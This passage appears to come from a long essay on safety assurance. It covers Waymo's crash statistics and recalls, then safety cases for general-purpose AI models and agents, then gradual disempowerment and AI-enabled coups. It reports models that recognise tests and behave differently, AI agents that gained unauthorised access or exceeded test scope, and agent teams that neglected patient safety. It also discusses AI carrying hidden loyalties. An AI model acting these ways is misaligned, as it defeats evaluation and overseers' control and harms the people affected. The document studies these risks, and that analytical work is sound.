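Millions of earlier miles could not have revealed the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars, because a later software release introduced it. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

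After an update, engineers usually argue that most behaviour is unchanged and keep the evidence about that behaviour. In this case, a change to prediction altered the effect of a feature that had caused no such trouble before, so the argument requires careful analysis of how the system's parts interact.

Waymo also updates its software much faster than its fleet can drive the miles needed to study deaths. The fleet added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). At that pace, it would need over 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one version of the software. Waymo began replacing the August 2025 release within three months.

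### What the robotaxi record shows about crashes

Common crashes take far fewer miles to measure. In Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a human driver, and people drove about 222 billion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the main results:

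| Comparison, per mile driven | Waymo relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes in Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes in Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes in San Francisco | 35% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes in Austin | 4% more (small sample) |

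The overall result comes from 64 driverless crashes. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, based on the rate of 4.06 per million miles in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Chance alone could plausibly move a count of 64 to between 49 and 82, still far below 200. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

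The IIHS researchers had to filter the crash records before they could compare anything. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but until a rule change in 2025 these included trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers often don't report even serious crashes. The researchers removed about a quarter of the records because they were duplicates or otherwise unsuitable. They then read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them.

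That judgement could be wrong, but under-reporting of crashes by human drivers probably biases the comparison against Waymo. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so police records understate the human crash rate.

Teoh and colleagues' main criticism of federal reporting is that companies don't have to disclose how far their vehicles travel or whether a person was driving. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, so the study gives no crash rates for Waymo's competitors. The researchers also warn that reading every report by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

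Waymo has published a longer record, which it updated in September 2026. By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, which depend partly on how it adjusts the human injury rate. It raises that rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, though the reduction would still be about 74% without this step. It also adjusts the rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This may help explain why Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the institute finds only 35% fewer police-reportable ones. The two figures also cover different kinds of crash and different years, but both sources find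 a large overall reduction.

### What it shows about deaths

Waymo's summary figures combine deaths with serious injuries. They show 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, or three instead of the 58 predicted from the human rate. Allowing for chance, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate. The count could rise because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining the police report.

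Deaths alone are roughly twenty times rarer, so the evidence on them is weaker. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. On Waymo's figures, at most three of its crashes by June 2026 were fatal. The table shows what the 271.3 million miles would imply for each possible number of fatal crashes.

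| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for, but its record does not yet show that its cars kill less often than human drivers. The record includes one fatal crash. If there are no others and the fleet keeps up its mid-2026 pace, the record could show this in the spring of 2027.

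Leaving out the crash involving the stationary Waymo because the car did nothing wrong would make the comparison unfair, since the human figure also includes deaths that a given driver could not have prevented. The comparison is still rough, because 1.09 is an average for all American roads and Waymo operates in a few cities. The sharp fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths as well, provided that serious injuries and deaths are linked in the same way for robotaxis as for human drivers. They would not be if the cars had a rare fault that was unusually deadly.

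### The San Francisco blackout

The bound also assumes that failures are independent, which they were not during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, but these crossings were not 7,000 independent tests, because all the cars relied on the same remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests.

An example with made-up numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends five. Every car gets a prompt reply, and a year of ordinary driving reveals no problem. In a blackout, the cars drive as well as before, but the fleet sends 30 requests a minute. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for a reply.

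Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. By December it had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, and he phoned the company's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

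Other causes may have contributed. Outside experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone coverage, which would have cut cars off from the remote staff. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that a poor system for sorting requests might have made the delays keep growing. Waymo's account mentions none of these causes.

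For failures like this, the number of miles is the wrong measure of experience. The relevant count is of city-wide emergencies, and there have been very few. Even if a fleet came through three blackouts without trouble, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one would be 63%. (For so few trials the exact calculation is (1 − p)³ = 0.05.)

Crash statistics also rarely include blocked streets. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo that held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March. Such a delay could lead to a death without raising Waymo's crash rate, because the federal rule covers collisions.

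### School buses and the limits of a fix

The school-bus fault caused no collisions either, so it did not appear in the crash record. Much of the evidence came from outside the company. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. School buses there carry cameras that film passing vehicles.

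The federal inquiry is examining why most of the known incidents came after Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars. Those incidents show that the update did not eliminate the hazard, but their number alone doesn't show whether the rate fell. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix was longer and the fleet was growing. To compare the rates, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

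At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This incident would still have happened if the software update had worked perfectly, because the remote agent made the error.

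Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo may well drive more safely around school buses than people do, but unlike them, it could remove a hazard from all its cars at once.

### The freeway recalls

The same error can also appear in many robotaxis at once, because the cars run the same software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. These thirteen mistakes were not independent, so if one had led to a fatal crash, others might have done so within hours, while the average crash rate over many millions of miles still looked good.

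Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better and slow down inside them. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

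California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted its freeway trips nationwide and on 19 November filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents but was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

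The other recall concerned junctions where police or emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

Waymo's favourable crash comparison provides little evidence of safety on freeways, because its human benchmark excludes them. A safety case for freeway driving would need separate evidence, including from construction zones.

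### Claims the record can support

The operating record strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The institute and Waymo used different methods and both found a large gap, and the data include enough crashes to rule out luck. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, though it comes from Waymo alone, and the evidence on deaths is promising but inconclusive.

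A record of ordinary driving is much weaker evidence about faults that a new release introduces, errors that many cars make together, and emergencies that affect a whole city. More ordinary miles will add little, so a company has to create the relevant conditions on purpose. It can send its remote staff a surge of simulated requests, or give an update to a few cars before the rest, as Waymo did over 12 days with the school-bus fix. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Axios that Waymo should stage mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials to take part. A drill cannot measure how often a real blackout would cause gridlock, but it could have exposed the queue of requests to remote staff before the San Francisco blackout.

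## When the component is a general-purpose model or agent

A pedestrian detector does one task, and engineers can work out from the rest of the car how well it must do it. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can be used for many tasks its developer did not list in advance. The same model may help a hospital decide whom to treat, write software for a bank and answer a teenager's questions. Companies also run such models as agents, giving the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and letting it take many steps by itself.

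A hospital can still follow the methods from York, because it can describe its wards, staff and patients. The developer's task is harder, because it has to decide whether to release the model before knowing how people will use it.

### Where the usual steps weaken

SACE and AMLAS depend on a description of where the system will work, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not have one. The model learns largely by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, so nobody can check that text for completeness against a list of intended uses. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs is also less useful when almost any request resembles something in the training text.

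The list of hazards is incomplete for a related reason. Developers of general-purpose models find out what a model can do after training it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*), whereas aircraft designers specify what a part will do before building it. Some unexpected behaviour appears only under conditions close to real use. An analyst can work through the ways a brake command could be unsafe, but not through every command an agent might run.

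When thousands of products use one model, a single fault can appear in all of them. A hospital might buy a second product from another supplier to check the first, without realising that both use the same model. It would then wrongly count the second product as an independent backup in its failure budget.

The hospital may not control when its model changes, either. Lee and colleagues note that developers can update proprietary models without notice, so the system that an assessor approved may no longer exist. Suppose a hospital wants to show that its triage tool misses at most 5% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the 3/n rule, it needs 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 cases without a miss, which takes six months at ten cases a month. New models arrive faster than that. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1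 only twelve weeks after its assessment of Mythos 5. The hospital can quickly rerun 60 stored cases on each new version, but this shows only how the tool handles patients like those already on file.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This also weakens statistical estimates of a model's failure rate. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a harmful act, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 are informative, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests can't bound its failure rate in use, however many there are. A model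 may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but an assessor would have to show that this is the case.

### Assuring the model itself

Developers have mostly responded by trying to assure the model. They test its most dangerous capabilities, add safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and argue from the results in a published risk report. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the main arguments they can make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, or it can be trusted not to try. The paper also rates sixteen supporting arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for much more powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

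Anthropic has published several reports of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

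In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

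It is legitimate to argue that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited, as with a shuttle that moves at walking pace. But the argument no longer holds once a more capable model replaces the old one, and developers release more capable models every few months.

Evaluators are also finding it harder to show where a model's abilities end. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the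 company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders have limited means of checking these arguments. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Review can still have an effect. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

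Older industries have learned why a developer's own argument needs this scrutiny. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by Feakins, Habli and Morgan on safety cases for the most advanced models, cites the Nimrod Review of 2009, which followed the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. The review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

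### Assuring each use

Dobbe's account of Leveson's theory treats safety as a property of whole systems, so better scrutiny of the model alone would not satisfy Dobbe. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models plus other components, such as interfaces and filters, and defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that these definitions leave out the people and procedures around the software, and so also leave out remedies such as training staff, changing a protocol or banning a use.

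Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety applies to models too. Accurate facial recognition can help someone target a minority, while a wrong weather forecast seldom endangers an aircraft, because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe also objects to calling harm "unintended" just because a user did not foresee it. Developers who know that a model malfunctions in certain settings can foresee the harm, and they should not leave laypeople to catch it.

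Dobbe's most radical argument concerns what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what an engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure pushes developers to patch the software again rather than redesign it. Leveson warns that the worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe sees general-purpose models as the extreme case, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and advises many safety-critical users to choose simpler models.

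Several incidents in 2026 support the emphasis on whole systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. Leveson's theory predicts this kind of error, because the controller's information about the process was wrong. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of 481 million found no others of similar severity.

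In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents went beyond the scope of the test, the test environment did not contain them, and their supervisors did not stop them in time.

Safety also depends on how the model itself behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. These conditions made harm possible in every run, but the model overstepped in only about a fifth of them. The figure is weak evidence of how often a product with safeguards would do the same.

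Assuring each use separately also leaves a gap, because some dangers do not belong to any one use. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A hospital's safety case cannot cover someone who seeks such help from the same model through another product. Safeguards in most products would not be enough either, since that person needs only one product that lacks them. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, mostly for purposes that will never have a safety case. Dobbe's advice to choose a simpler model suits an organisation with a defined task, but the developer of a general-purpose model can do little to follow it except not build the model.

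### When good agents form a worse team

If safety is a property of the whole system, a team of agents could behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, giving the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

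In one task the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers then ran the software on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

No software could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 people, which costs

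27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500,

or $1,445 per patient. Software that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 people, so it would catch half the cases at best. The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money, and the researchers measured how the choice changed when a team made it.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of cases than one agent working alone. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

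In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways of organising the teams, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. The table gives the average gain in safety over the basic team, in percentage points. A safety lead is one coder who is responsible for the finished system and can change any file. The safety document is a specification that the project manager writes before dividing the work.

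| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

In the sepsis task, naming a safety lead closed the gap on average, but adding a group chat did not. The effects varied widely between models. The chat raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but had no effect on Sonnet 4.6's, and the lead had no effect on Opus 4.1's. On the recommender, a lead alone produced no significant gain and the chat produced a small one. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably across both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

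The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. Making one coder responsible for the whole system largely closed the gap, but telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it did not.

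The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the three behaviours, using another Claude model to read the transcripts. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. The sepsis score also sets no limit on caution, since software that treats all 100 patients, at $4,000 each, gets full marks for safety. Every agent was a Claude model, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

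### Can one safety case cover both?

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to bring together assurance of the model and assurance of its use. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case combines social and technical arguments, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context.

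The BIG Argument begins with the ethics of using the system in its setting, then applies SACE to the system as a whole. Engineers then use AMLAS for a component trained for one purpose, or an argument based on *Safety Cases* for a general-purpose model. This order meets Dobbe's demand to start from the context of use, without ruling out general-purpose models altogether.

The parts of a safety case can each be sound without supporting each other. Suppose the hospital follows the BIG Argument and claims that its triage tool misses at most 5% of sepsis cases, and the developer supplies an argument that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Even if the developer is right, that is not evidence of how often the tool misses sepsis. The two arguments address different dangers, so the hospital still has to find its own evidence for the 5% claim.

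Developers could provide more useful evidence by testing behaviour that matters in many settings, such as whether a model reports its own mistakes or keeps to its assigned task. But the hospital could not assume that results for one agent would hold for a team, so it would have to test the arrangement it plans to use. In the study of AI teams, keeping to the assigned task was part of the problem, because coders ignored faults outside their own part of the software.

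Lee and colleagues offer templates for some of the missing links and apply them to a tool that helps a government evaluate tenders. There is often no correct answer to test such a tool against, so its safety case may argue that it is no worse than the existing process. That argument is weaker if nobody ever assessed the existing process. For models that keep changing, they propose software that updates the safety case after each new test, independent validators who check it, and a registry that stores approved versions. This could solve the hospital's problem with stale evidence if the developer announced every change and shared its test results, but a template cannot make the developer do so.

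The two kinds of assurance are easiest to join when one company both builds a model and uses it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor in that position can, in principle, study the model, its safeguards and the staff who supervise it as a single system. To get even part of that view, a hospital that buys access to a model would need a contract that provides for a fixed version, notice of changes and reports of failures at other customers. For sepsis triage, the hospital could instead use a smaller model trained for that one purpose, as Dobbe recommends, and assure it with AMLAS.

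## How AI could disrupt a society from within

A hospital that assures its sepsis tool well has good reason to think the tool is safe for its patients. But if most employers adopt similar AI tools, none of their safety cases will cover the combined effects on wages, taxes and public life.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could go badly wrong. It argues that people influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI comes to do most of the work, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people, and strikes and boycotts will lose their force. Humanity could permanently lose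 its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and think it could plausibly lead to human extinction or a similar outcome.

### Work and public revenue

In the economic version of the argument, AI does a job more cheaply than a person, and companies that keep paying people lose business to those that do not. Displaced workers look for other work, but AI can do much of that too. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and income tax shrinks with them. The government makes up the loss by taxing AI companies and the firms that use their products. It then gains little revenue from educating its citizens or keeping them healthy, and citizens lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

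Displaced workers would probably find something else worth doing. American workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, including through electrification and the spread of computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move into more complex work. AI that could do almost any mental task might take the new work as well. People might become easier to replace before AI can do their jobs, because students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to acquire.

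*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the resulting government with a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Many rentier states neglect schools and courts because the oil brings in money whether or not citizens are productive, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

Rich countries are still far from that position. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If total revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to rise to 2.6 times their 2022 level to reach the Norwegian share and 6.5 times to reach the Saudi one. Most companies that pay these taxes still need human workers and customers, so a higher share would not by itself end a government's dependence on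 its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues describe one outcome in which people lose most of their say over what the economy produces but still live comfortably on state payments or shares in AI companies. They also describe a worse outcome, in which businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

### What employment data show

Employment studies can test the beginning of this chain. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how easily language models could automate their tasks. The table shows how employment changed after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

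| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | about +4% |
| All occupations, ages 22–25 | about −2% |
| Two most exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | about −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | about +10% |

The data show no widespread loss of jobs, but the number of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of their peers in less exposed occupations. If it had kept pace, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% below 110. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. The same measure was 15% in July 2025.

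The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way, which matters because the argument about revenue depends on wages shrinking across the economy.

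Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap narrows when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

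The timing of the fall in hiring suggests more than one cause. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then AI was much more capable and many more firms were using it, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

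Unemployment figures show less sign of an effect. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching, or had not yet begun, added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the result.

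These findings are compatible with the payroll data. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, an exposed occupation has hired one fewer young person, but the graduate still counts as employed. That would harm the graduate's career without raising unemployment.

The most direct test is whether the employers that adopted AI are the ones that cut jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. It compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged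 chatbot use than at others.

Humlum and Vestergaard's result is strong evidence against large early effects inside the firms that adopted chatbots, but it doesn't cover every effect on the labour market. For example, if companies use chatbots for work they used to buy from a translation agency, the agency may stop hiring while its customers' payrolls stay the same. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work unaided.

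The evidence so far supports a limited claim, that AI has probably played some part in weak entry-level hiring. None of these studies measures labour's share of national income or tax revenue, so the later steps of the chain remain predictions. Weak entry-level hiring could still matter later, because employers that train few juniors now will have few experienced workers in ten years and more reason to rely on AI.

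### Whether voters could keep the benefits

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that a permanent underclass cannot last in a democracy because citizens whose work has lost its value can still vote. Few politicians in either main American party believe in leaving everything to markets, and voters in both parties dislike AI. A government would have to respond to widespread economic pain, and would probably do so better if it had prepared.

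Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine respond that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and that few countries have both. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti's 2019 finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding also supports optimism about today's established democracies, which would be in much the same position as Norway when they received their AI wealth.

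Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government could solve the economic problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Having lost the bargaining power they had as workers and taxpayers, citizens would have to rely on elections to protect them, which works only if officials and soldiers carry out the results.

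### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A leader who wants to stay in power illegally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Officials can also leak a plan, delay it or resign. A ruler who expects such resistance has to treat the security forces and the communities they come from with some care.

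Oil states provide some evidence that fear of resistance restrains rulers. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt pushed most Gulf monarchies, particularly Oman, to build welfare states. The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. But if the explanation is right, an autocrat who no longer feared revolt would have less reason to share the country's wealth.

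*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only that leader. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to take power through planning, persuasion and hacking.

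An example with made-up numbers shows how much could change. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 go along is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

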